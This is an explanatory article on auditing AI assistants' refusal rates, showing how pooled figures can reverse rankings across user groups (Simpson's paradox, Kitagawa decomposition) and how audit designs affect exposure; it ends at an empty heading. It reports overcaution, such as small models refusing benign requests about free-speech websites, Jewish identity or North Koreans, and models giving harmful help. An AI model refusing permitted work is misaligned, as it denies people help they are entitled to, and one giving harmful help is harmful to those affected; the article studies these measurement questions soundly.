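# Comparing refusal rates of AI assistants across different user populations: when pooled figures reverse the ranking, and whether audits must report by user group

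## What does an audit of refusals measure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. Their makers train the underlying models and build filters around them so that the assistants refuse when an answer could help someone do serious harm. These measures also block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. An audit of refusals counts how often each of these outcomes occurs. The company itself, an outside evaluator or academic researchers may conduct the audit. They usually report a handful of percentages, which readers use to decide which of two assistants is safer or more helpful. Those percentages depend a good deal on what the auditor counted and whose requests were included.

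### Two ways to fail

A *refusal* is a reply in which the assistant declines to do some or all of what the user asked. For example, an assistant might refuse to help write a letter that threatens a neighbour, and few people would object.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a benign request, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of benign requests that an assistant refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to give a user guidance on setting up a website for debatable content, with an emphasis on free speech.

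Harmful output is the opposite failure, such as when a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages and the assistant explains. The *harmful-output rate* is the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers with harmful help.

The first rate covers only benign requests and the second only harmful ones, so neither can be calculated from the other. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across their 21 models (r = −0.032), although one might expect cautious models to refuse more benign requests and permissive models to comply with more harmful ones. Four of the models show how far apart the rates can be. The figures come from OR-Bench, a test set known for harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

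| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

An auditor who published only the first column would rank the DeepSeek model first and omit that it helped with nearly a third of the harmful requests. Airavata, a model from India, does badly in both columns, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe either. The second column is less reliable than the first, because the two other language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used to grade the replies agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harm.

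A refusal rate also depends on how the audit counts the many replies that decline one part of a request and answer the rest. *UpSafe°C* (2025), a paper on a training method for adjustable safety, separates full from partial refusals on 1,000 difficult but benign prompts. The new method produced full refusals on 30.1% of them, against 39.9% for a model with conventional safety training. With partial refusals included, the figures were 39.8% and 40.9%, so nearly all of the advantage came from turning full refusals into partial ones. This may well be an improvement, since a partial refusal can still contain a useful answer, but an audit that counts both kinds as refusals would show a difference of only 1.1 percentage points.

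A refusal also doesn't guarantee a harmless reply. In the 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes a user who asked for an injection dose of an illegal drug. The model declined to name one but explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many replies of this type as harmful, although many of the replies also discouraged drug use. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of counting every reply without a refusal as compliance, and uses separate labels for refusal and for harm. An audit that reports both rates has to grade each reply once for refusal and once for harm.

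### A share of what?

The rate of harmful output depends on which conversations are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two rates for sexual content from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of conversations built around cases that OpenAI's earlier models handled poorly, 5.2% of replies in this category broke the company's rules. For ordinary use, OpenAI forecast violations in about 0.07% of conversation turns. It made this forecast by taking past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, having the new model write a new final reply to each, and grading the results automatically. Using the same method, it forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns.

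Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A rate per harmful request measures how reliably the assistant refuses when someone asks for something harmful. OpenAI's hard set only approximates this, since the company chose it for difficulty. A rate per request of any kind measures how much harmful output comes with a given volume of use, which depends on the users as well as the assistant. For example, if an assistant gives harmful help with 5% of harmful requests, that help makes up 0.05% of all its replies when one request in a hundred is harmful, and 0.005% when one in a thousand is.

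The choice of prompts can even affect which model does better. On the hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (5.2% against 5.6%), but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. In simulated ordinary traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often (0.07% against 0.05%), and OpenAI judged that increase statistically significant.

Some audits also exclude refusals from the denominator. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that researchers who look for biased language often discard refusals before scoring, because "I can't assist with that" gives them no content to score. The reported rate of biased replies is then a share of the remaining replies, and readers can't tell how many were excluded unless they know the refusal rate. In the paper's own experiment, 154 of 720 replies were excluded this way, all from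 one of the three models tested.

### The model and the assistant that people meet

A *deployed assistant* is the model together with its system prompt, filters and access rules, as users meet it. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, can have a large effect. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, as a software developer might use it, and with the near-final prompt for its consumer site, claude.ai. With the prompt, the harmful-output rate fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while the over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%. The harmful-output rate of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, fell from 3.7% to 1.5%. Adding the prompt therefore changed which model had the lower harmful-output rate, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

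Neither test included the filters, which are separate programs that monitor a conversation and can block a reply. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates how much this omission can matter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, sent requests from a hazardous area of biology to several versions of OpenAI's model. An early version with the biology filters switched off refused 2.1% of them, while every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. An audit of the early model without its filters would have found almost no refusals, although a user making the same requests with the safeguards on would have been refused every time.

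SecureBio notes that developers have reason to test the model without its filters, because attackers may get around them and leave only the model's own refusals. But the resulting rates describe one layer of protection, not the refusal rates that the public experiences. The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leave out the system-level safeguards, and the company adds that error rates on these deliberately hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

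A blocked request does not always end in a refusal, because a less capable model may answer it instead, which is called *fallback*. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's apps do this by default for most requests that the filters on its Fable models block, and they tell the user which model answered. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set it up. The same request to the same model can therefore get a weaker model's answer in an app and no answer through the API. The filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

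Auditors have not agreed on how to count fallback answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that when Claude Fable 5 appeared, Artificial Analysis included fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, while Vals AI met refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The deployed assistant can also change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update to the biology filters cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

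Two people can send the same prompt to the same product and get different replies by design, because some access rules depend on the user. Anthropic lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose in cybersecurity apply to a verification programme for its Opus models. OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more widely when its systems have flagged the user as a possible high risk.

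### Who asks, and whom the request is about

A fairness auditor examines one assistant at a time to find out whether some users get worse service than others. In a table with a row for each user group and a column for each assistant, the auditor compares the figures within a column. Somebody who wants to know which assistant is better compares the figures within each row. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. An assistant that refuses 20% of benign requests from everybody treats users equally, but it is worse for every user than one that refuses 2% from adults and 5% from teenagers.

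The word "group" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the people who make requests or to the people the requests are about. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* makes a related distinction between first-person fairness, which concerns the effect of bias on the person using the chatbot, and third-person fairness, which concerns institutions that use AI to make decisions about other people, for instance when screening job applicants. The study examined first-person fairness, looking at how a user's name influences the replies.

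Much of the published evidence on unequal refusals concerns the people described in the prompt. Kashif and colleagues wrote prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, and asked three small models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. In a second set, about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60 times. The original search pattern missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans in the second set because they contained a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without a correction, the ratio between the two nationalities would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. No North Korean sent any of the prompts, so the experiment gives no refusal rate for North Korean users.

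Some prompts describe the person who writes them. In one prompt from Al Hasan and Biswas, the writer expresses pride in being Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. If real traffic resembles the test, Jewish users who write about their own lives would get such refusals more often than other people do. But a history teacher of any background can get them too, and a Jewish user who wants help with a spreadsheet will not. The refusal rate for requests that mention a group is therefore a poor substitute for the rate that members of the group experience, which is the rate an audit needs to compare user populations.

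### From group rates to a pooled rate

A *user group* is a part of the user population that the auditor counts separately, for example by age, language, profession or access tier. Statisticians call it a stratum. The *user mix* is the share of an assistant's requests that comes from each user group. The *pooled rate* is the refusal rate over all requests.

Take an invented assistant that receives 1,000 benign requests, 200 from health workers and 800 from everyone else. It refuses 10% of the first and 2% of the second, which makes 20 refusals plus 16, or 36 in 1,000. The same sum in terms of rates is:

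0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The pooled rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the requests. This holds exactly for any number of groups if the weights and the rates refer to the same kind of request. An over-refusal rate is weighted by each group's share of the benign requests, and a harmful-output rate by each group's share of the harmful ones.

If health workers now send half of the benign requests, the pooled rate rises to 6%, although the assistant treats every user as before. Two assistants seldom have the same mix of users, so the one that refuses less often in every group can still have the higher pooled rate. When do pooled rates of refusal or harmful output rank two assistants differently from the rates within each user group? Should an audit standard require results by user group before anyone ranks the two?

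## How can an assistant that refuses every group less often refuse more overall?

Suppose that two assistants, A and B, each receive 10,000 benign requests. Some come from specialists, such as toxicologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work can trigger a filter for dangerous requests. The rest come from general users. A refuses 2% of general users' requests and 20% of specialists' requests, while B refuses 3% and 25%. A refuses both groups less often, but specialists send 4,000 of the requests A receives and only 500 of those B receives.

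| User group | A: refusals | A: rate | B: refusals | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 120 of 6,000 | 2% | 285 of 9,500 | 3% |
| Specialists | 800 of 4,000 | 20% | 125 of 500 | 25% |
| Everyone | 920 of 10,000 | 9.2% | 410 of 10,000 | 4.1% |

A's pooled rate is more than twice B's. This is a *reversal*, in which one assistant has the lower rate in every group but the higher pooled rate. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox, although the arithmetic contains no contradiction. A refused 920 requests and B refused 410. The difference arises because 800 of A's refusals went to specialists, whom both assistants refuse often, and B has few specialist users.

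A reader who chose B for its lower pooled rate would get more refusals than with A, whichever group the reader belonged to. If all of B's users moved to A and made the same requests, they would get 290 refusals instead of 410, and if A's users moved to B, they would get 1,180 instead of 920. These comparisons assume that specialists ask both assistants for similar things. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states the general rule as a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. Moving the same people from one assistant to the other meets that condition, but comparing the pooled rates doesn't, because A and B have different shares of specialists.

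### Splitting the gap

The 5.1-percentage-point difference between the pooled rates depends on both how each assistant treats each group and who uses each assistant. Demographers have the same problem with death rates, because a town with many retired people can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its death rate is lower at every age. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two effects. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains her formula and how it relates to a method economists use for wage gaps.

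Applied to refusals, the formula needs four quantities for each user group k. The refusal rates of A and B in the group are aₖ and bₖ. The group's shares of A's requests and of B's requests are pₖ and qₖ. With Σ meaning a sum over all groups, the formula is:

pooled rate of A − pooled rate of B = Σ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(aₖ − bₖ) + Σ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(pₖ − qₖ)

The first sum is the part due to the group rates. It weights the difference between the assistants' refusal rates in each group by the group's average share in the two mixes. The second sum is the part due to the user mix. It weights the difference in each group's share by the group's average refusal rate. The formula is exact for any number of groups because multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms in pₖbₖ and qₖaₖ and leaves Σpₖaₖ − Σqₖbₖ, the difference between the pooled rates.

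For A and B, in percentage points:

Group rates: 0.775 × (2 − 3) + 0.225 × (20 − 25) = −1.9

User mix: 2.5 × (0.60 − 0.95) + 22.5 × (0.40 − 0.05) = +7.0

A refuses every group less often than B does, which lowers its pooled refusal rate by 1.9 points relative to B's. Its larger share of specialists raises the rate by 7.0 points, so A's observed pooled rate is 5.1 points higher than B's.

Averaging the two mixes is a convention, and other choices give different splits. If the auditor weights the differences in group rates by A's mix alone, the split is −2.6 for the rates and +7.7 for the mix. With B's mix, it is −1.2 and +6.3. Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that separates out the interaction between rates and mix. With B as the baseline, it gives −1.2 for the rates, +7.7 for the mix and −1.4 for the interaction. In all of these versions, A's lower group rates reduce its overall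 refusal rate, but its mix raises it by more. An auditor who publishes such a split still needs to state which weights it uses.

The method is useful for auditing private conversations because, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, a researcher needs only the rates and proportions, not the individual records. A company could publish a table as small as the one above, and outsiders could do the calculation without seeing the conversations.

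Al Hasan and Biswas use a related adjustment in their refusal audit, which compares demographic groups that appear in prompts. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group whose prompts are more often toxic will have a higher refusal rate even if the group itself doesn't affect the models' refusals. They therefore recalculate each group's refusal rate using the mix of toxic and other prompts in the whole benchmark. If the adjusted rate differs from the original, the prompt mix accounts for at least part of the observed disparity.

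### When a reversal is possible

A reversal can happen only if the assistants have different user mixes. If the mixes are identical, pₖ equals qₖ in every group, so the second sum in Kitagawa's formula is zero. When A has the lower rate in every group, each term in the first sum is negative or zero, and at least one is negative because some group sends requests. A's pooled rate must then be lower too.

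With two groups, the formula's second sum simplifies to the difference in the specialists' share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average refusal rates. In the example this is 0.35 × 20 points, or 7.0 points. A can look worse only if a larger share of its users come from the group that gets more refusals and this product is larger than A's advantage within the groups (1.9 points). If specialists got no more refusals than other people, A would not look worse however many of them it served. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the underlying theorem, that a reversal requires the grouping to be related to both the option chosen and the outcome.

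A reversal also requires the ranges of the two assistants' group rates to overlap. A pooled rate is an average, so it can't be higher than the highest group rate or lower than the lowest. Replacing every aₖ in Σpₖaₖ with A's highest group rate can only raise the sum or leave it unchanged, and because the shares add up to one, the new sum equals that highest rate. The same argument with the lowest rate gives the lower bound. So if A's highest group rate is below B's lowest, A's pooled rate is lower than B's, whatever each assistant's mix of users.

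In the example, A's refusal rates range from 2% to 20% and B's from 3% to 25%. Whenever two ranges overlap like this, some pair of user mixes will reverse the ranking, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Mittal (1991). If almost all of A's users were specialists and almost all of B's were general users, for instance, their pooled rates would be close to 20% and 3% respectively.

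An auditor can check whether the ranges overlap without knowing the user mix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives over-refusal rates for two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of benign test prompts through the API and 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt. Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%. The highest rate for Opus 5 is below the lowest for Sonnet 5, so no division of requests between the API and claude.ai could make Opus 5 look worse on these figures. The gap is narrow, though, and the published margins of error (0.47% ± 0.08 and 0.59% ± 0.05) just overlap. The check also covers only this grouping. Rates for particular languages or subjects could fall outside these ranges, so an auditor who grouped users by language would have to check again.

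If the ranges do overlap, the next thing to find out is how different the mixes would have to be. Let s be the specialists' share of A's requests, and keep B's mix as it is, with a pooled rate of 4.1%. A's pooled rate in percent is 2 + 18s, so A looks worse when:

2 + 18s > 4.1, or s > 11.7%

Specialists send 5% of B's requests, so A looks worse once its share of specialist requests is about seven percentage points higher. A difference of that size could come from one large contract with a hospital group. If B had no specialists, A would look worse once specialists sent more than 5.6% of its requests. If specialists sent more than about 77% of B's requests, B's pooled rate would be above 20%, and A could not look worse whatever its mix of users.

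### Harmful output

The same arithmetic applies to harmful-output rates, weighted by each group's share of harmful requests. Anthropic tested the API and claude.ai set-ups on harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports the percentage of replies that did not facilitate the harm, so the harmful-output rate is 100% minus that figure. The last row of the table, which is not from Anthropic, assumes that 60% of Sonnet 5's harmful requests and 20% of Opus 5's come through the API.

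| Route | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 3.33% | 3.66% |
| claude.ai prompt | 0.80% | 1.46% |
| Pooled, with assumed mixes | 2.32% | 1.90% |

Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 on both routes but worse in the pooled figures. Kitagawa's formula splits the pooled gap of 0.42 points into −0.53 from the difference in rates within each route and +0.95 from the difference in the mix of routes. If the API's share of harmful requests stayed at 20% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 would look worse overall whenever its own API share exceeded about 43%.

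These mixes are invented, so the result is not evidence that such a reversal has happened. The tests also left out the production safeguards, so the rates for the deployed assistants could be quite different. Real harmful requests may be easier or harder to recognise than the test prompts. Still, the example shows that the gaps between actual models can be small enough for a plausible difference in users to reverse them.

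Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 through the API (5.33%) but better with the claude.ai prompt (0.47%). In a *crossover* like this, each model has the lower rate in some groups, so the overall order depends on how the groups are weighted. Giving both models the same mix of groups rules out a reversal between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but it does not settle the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. With equal mixes, Fable 5.1 has the lower pooled rate if less than about 37% of the harmful requests come through the API, and Opus 5 does if the share is higher.

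### Where the paradox comes from

Karl Pearson and his colleagues described a version of the problem in 1899, and Udny Yule described another in 1903. It is now called Simpson's paradox, after a short paper by Simpson (1951), *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*. Simpson already described the dangers of combining such tables as well known.

Simpson used the same set of numbers for two stories. In the first, a baby has dirtied some of the cards in a pack. Red cards are less likely than black ones to be a king, queen or jack, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones, but in the whole pack colour makes no difference. In the second, treated men survive more often than untreated men (62% against 57%), and treated women more often than untreated women (44% against 40%), but overall half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. Simpson thought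 that the combined table gave the sensible answer for the cards and the separate tables gave it for the patients. Later writers explained this difference in terms of cause and effect.

In both stories the association disappears when the groups are combined, but it doesn't reverse. Pearl credits Cohen and Nagel with first noting a true reversal, in 1934, and Colin Blyth with first calling it a paradox, in 1972. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) recounts Blyth's explanation, which applies to assistants A and B. Each overall rate is a weighted average of group rates, and the two averages use different weights.

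A vote in the US House of Representatives provides a complete reversal with real numbers. Linusson and Stamps (2018), in *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, use the vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964:

| Region | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Northern states | 144 of 152 (95%) | 137 of 161 (85%) |
| Southern states | 8 of 91 (9%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
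| All states | 152 of 243 (63%) | 137 of 172 (80%) |

Democrats supported the bill at a higher rate than Republicans in both regions but at a lower rate overall. Southern members, who nearly all voted against it, made up 37% of the Democrats who voted and 6% of the Republicans. These shares are close to the 40% and 5% for specialists in the invented example. Only 11 of the Republicans were Southern, though, so the comparison in the South rests on very few votes.

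### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known case concerns graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If sex had made no difference to an applicant's overall chance of admission, it would have admitted 277 more women. Chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

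Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. They could use 85 of the 101 departments, because the other 16 had no women applicants or had turned nobody away. Four of the 85 showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six showed a statistically significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. These shortfalls could not account for the missing 277 women.

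The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had treated both sexes alike, and added up the results. Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than this total. The probability of a surplus at least that large arising by chance was 0.0016.

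In the figures that Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) use for six large Berkeley departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in the other two. Berkeley was therefore a crossover, although people sometimes retell the study as if women had done better in every department. Pooling the applications to these six departments gives admission rates of about 45% for men and 30% for women. When Freedman and colleagues weighted the departments the same way for both sexes, the resulting standardised rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. This put women ahead, as it would in a full reversal, but in a crossover a different set of shared weights could have put men ahead again.

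The Berkeley admissions data show that pooled refusal rates can rank assistants in the wrong order even when no assistant has the lowest rate in every group. A large sample doesn't prevent this. With more than 12,000 applications, the pooled difference between men and women was almost certainly not due to chance, but it did not come from departments rejecting women more often than men.

### How often do tables reverse?

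Reversals are rare in tables filled with random numbers. Pavlides and Perlman (2009) calculated how often they occur in tables with two options, two outcomes and two groups. If all possible sets of cell proportions are equally likely, exactly one table in 60 contains a reversal, as Hadjicostas proved. Half of these tables are crossovers, in which no reversal can occur, so the frequency in the other half is one in 30. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavlides and Perlman's simulations put the probability at no more than 3% under two standard assumptions about how the tables arise.

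The result depends on those assumptions. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) draws random tables from a family of distributions with one adjustable parameter. When this parameter is low, a few cells tend to hold most of each table's total, and reversals become more common. For assistants, such a table could mean that nearly all of one company's requests come from a single group, or that one group gets nearly all the refusals.

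An auditor should not treat one in 60 as the chance that the ranking of two real assistants will reverse. People don't pick their assistants at random, and a company that sells mainly to laboratories will have many more specialist users than one that sells to the general public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers can divide real data along many dimensions. Two assistants that show no reversal by age might show one by profession or language, so the chance of finding at least one reversal grows with the number of groupings the auditor tries.

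## Which kinds of audit are exposed to a reversal?

A reversal can happen only if the two assistants have different mixes of users, so an audit's exposure depends on who decided which requests each assistant received. The mixes are equal if an auditor sends both assistants the same prompts, but they almost certainly differ if the requests come from each assistant's own customers. Equal mixes can also become unequal before the auditor calculates any rates.

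### The same prompts for every assistant

The simplest design gives every assistant the same fixed set of prompts. Each type of prompt then makes up the same share of every assistant's total, which rules out a reversal but not a crossover.

The crossover between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harmful-output tests is an example. Fable 5.1's rate is 1.67 points higher than Opus 5's through the API and 0.99 points lower with the claude.ai prompt. If both models receive the same mix of requests, these differences cancel when about 37% of harmful requests come through the API, and Fable 5.1 does better overall only below that share. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's API rate, ±0.73 points, could alone put the threshold anywhere from about 29% to 51%. If 40% of harmful requests came through the API, we couldn't tell from these tests which model does better overall. A software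 developer who uses only the API doesn't need the overall comparison, because Opus 5 has the lower rate there.

Each model's rate on each route is also an average over subjects. According to Anthropic, most of the API gap between the two models comes from prompts about illegal substances. A test set with a smaller share of such prompts would have shown a smaller gap. The mix of prompts therefore determines how much each group counts, even if nobody intended it to. For instance, a set with equal numbers of prompts in each language gives Hindi the same weight as English, regardless of how many users write in each.

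Readers who see only the overall result can't undo this choice. Anthropic's main over-refusal table covers 16 policy areas and seven languages but gives a single figure for each model and route. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's figure is 0.13 percentage points lower than Opus 5's. In a separate table for child safety, the two models are almost level, at 0.17% and 0.19%. The main table doesn't show which policy areas or languages account for the wider overall gap.

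Tests of other abilities suggest that crossovers are common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions from 54 test sets by subject and compared 15 openly available models. It found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. Models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. Among pairs whose overall scores were within five percentage points, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points when averaged subject by subject. These tests scored correct answers, so the figures don't carry over to refusals, but the weighting works the same way.

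The study also found that test sets with similar purposes can have very different contents. Humanities and social science made up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare models, but more than half in each of two other general test sets. If two rival companies each report a refusal rate on their own prompts, the mixes differ and a reversal is again possible.

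Some auditors add a description of the user to each prompt. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 career questions to two models, each time with one of eight identities, such as a younger male immigrant professional. Every identity makes up one-eighth of the prompts to each model, so a reversal across identities is impossible. Neither model refused anybody, so refusals showed no crossover either. This design isolates the effect of the stated identity but leaves out differences in what the groups would really ask.

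### How equal mixes become unequal

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues retried failed calls to a model up to three times and excluded any that still failed from their analysis. This is a normal precaution against network faults, but if a company's filter blocks a prompt and returns an error, the auditor may mistake the refusal for a technical fault and discard it.

In the earlier example, assistant A refuses 2% of general users' requests and 20% of specialists', while B refuses 3% and 25%. If an auditor sends both the same 1,000 prompts, half of each kind, A's refusal rate is 11% and B's is 14%. Suppose a new filter on B then blocks 400 of the 500 specialist prompts, and the auditor logs them as failed calls and leaves them out of the rate. If B still refuses 25% of the remaining specialist prompts, its rate falls to 40 in 600, or 6.7%, which is lower than A's even though B has become much less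 useful to specialists. B would look better than A if more than 214 specialist prompts were excluded this way.

Comparing only the 600 prompts that both assistants answered or refused would restore the right order, with 5% for A and 6.7% for B. It would still leave out the 400 blocked prompts, which the auditor should count as refusals.

Failed gradings have the same effect if the grading model fails more often on one language or subject, and more often on one assistant's replies than on the other's. Unequal repeats also have this effect. If the auditor sends each specialist prompt to A five times and to B once, and pools the replies, A's rate rises from 11% to 17%, above B's 14%. Averaging the repeats of each prompt before averaging over prompts fixes this.

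Differences in settings and dates can be harder to notice. For models that users can run with or without extended "thinking", Anthropic combines the results from both settings. Fable 5.1 is available only with thinking on, so its results cover one setting. This reflects what users can choose, but it means the mix of settings differs between models. Anthropic also notes that older models' results differ from those in earlier system cards because it has updated the evaluations, so figures from a new card and an old one come from different tests.

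In multi-turn tests, even the prompts can differ between assistants. Anthropic uses a Claude model to play the user, following a written description of the person's aims and tactics. If the simulated user responds to what the assistant says, two assistants will receive different messages in the same scenario. Anthropic grades whole conversations, which keeps the weight of each scenario equal. Counting refused messages instead would give more weight to scenarios with longer conversations, and which scenarios run longer could differ between assistants.

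### Deployment logs

Logs record what people really asked, but each company has its own users, so a comparison of pooled refusal rates from two companies' logs is fully exposed to a reversal.

The same applies to one company's logs from before and after an update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. Some of this fall could come from a change in who was using ChatGPT or what they asked. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how common such conversations are may change as users' behaviour changes. But the company also ran fixed tests, which a change in users can't affect. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%.

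An evaluator with access to the logs can remove the difference in user mix by replaying the logged conversations through a new model. Both models then answer the same conversations, so pooling cannot reverse their ranking. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5.6 forecasts, using the method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

Anthropic did something similar for its cybersecurity filters. It sampled traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

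Replayed logs represent only the old model's users, though. If security engineers had stopped using an assistant because it refused too much, the sample would lack their requests, and the engineers might return when a more permissive version came out. The actual refusal rate could then be higher than the forecast, even if the new model refused every kind of request less often than the old one. Outsiders can rarely use this method to compare rival companies' models, because they would need private conversations from one of the companies.

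### Complaints and volunteers

A file of complaints contains refusals but not the requests that the assistant answered, so it can't give a refusal rate. Counting complaints per user doesn't solve the problem, because that figure depends on the user mix, how readily each group complains and how easy the company makes it to complain. An assistant with many professional customers could receive more complaints per user than a rival that refuses every group more often.

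Volunteer ratings have a known denominator, but the mix of prompts and models changes. On Chatbot Arena, two models answer the same prompt from a visitor, who votes for the better answer. The overall ranking combines these contests across different periods. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the English share of prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Over time, the site also stopped testing many models, and it tested some far more often than others. In early 2025, the most frequently sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%.

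The paper reports a simulation of how this can affect a ranking. Four invented models competed on two types of task, and the mix shifted from mainly the first type to mainly the second. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking of the four differed from the ranking when all stayed. The model that left had no chance to improve its score on the second type of task, and its absence also distorted the other models' scores. The models' strengths were chosen for the simulation, and the votes measure preference rather than refusals, but a site that ranked assistants by volunteers' reports of refusals would have the same weakness.

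### Randomised trials

A company can assign users at random to an old or a new version of its assistant. With many users and a constant split, both versions get nearly the same mix of users. But companies often give the new version to a small share of users at first, in case it is faulty, and increase that share later. A presentation by Microsoft (2009) gives a simplified example from website testing. The percentages are conversion rates, the share of users who take a desired action, such as buying something.

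| Day | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday (99% old, 1% new) | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) |
| Saturday (50% each) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) |
| Both days | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version does better on both days but worse overall. Both versions did poorly on Saturday, which supplied 98% of the new version's users but only 34% of the old version's. The days here correspond to user groups. Each day had a million users, so weighting the days equally corrects the comparison, giving 1.75% for the new version and 1.51% for the old. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, a paper from the same Microsoft team, warns that gradual expansion makes it easy to pick the wrong winner for this reason.

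A changing split can mislead even without a reversal. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated a trial of a new feature on a fantasy football site with two million visitors. The trial had a crossover, because the feature worked better for frequent visitors and the existing page worked better for infrequent ones. Frequent visitors tended to arrive early in the week. The experimenter correctly kept the existing page when the share of visitors on the new feature stayed at 10%. When the share rose to 50% halfway through, the unadjusted totals favoured the new feature, even though it was worse overall.

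The blog recommends averaging the results from each period with the same weights for both versions. Using only the last period is simpler but can fail, because many frequent visitors have already been assigned by then. Automated methods that keep sending more users to the apparent winner are even riskier, because the split changes continually. In the blog's simulations, such a method usually chose the wrong version.

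### Counting requests or counting users

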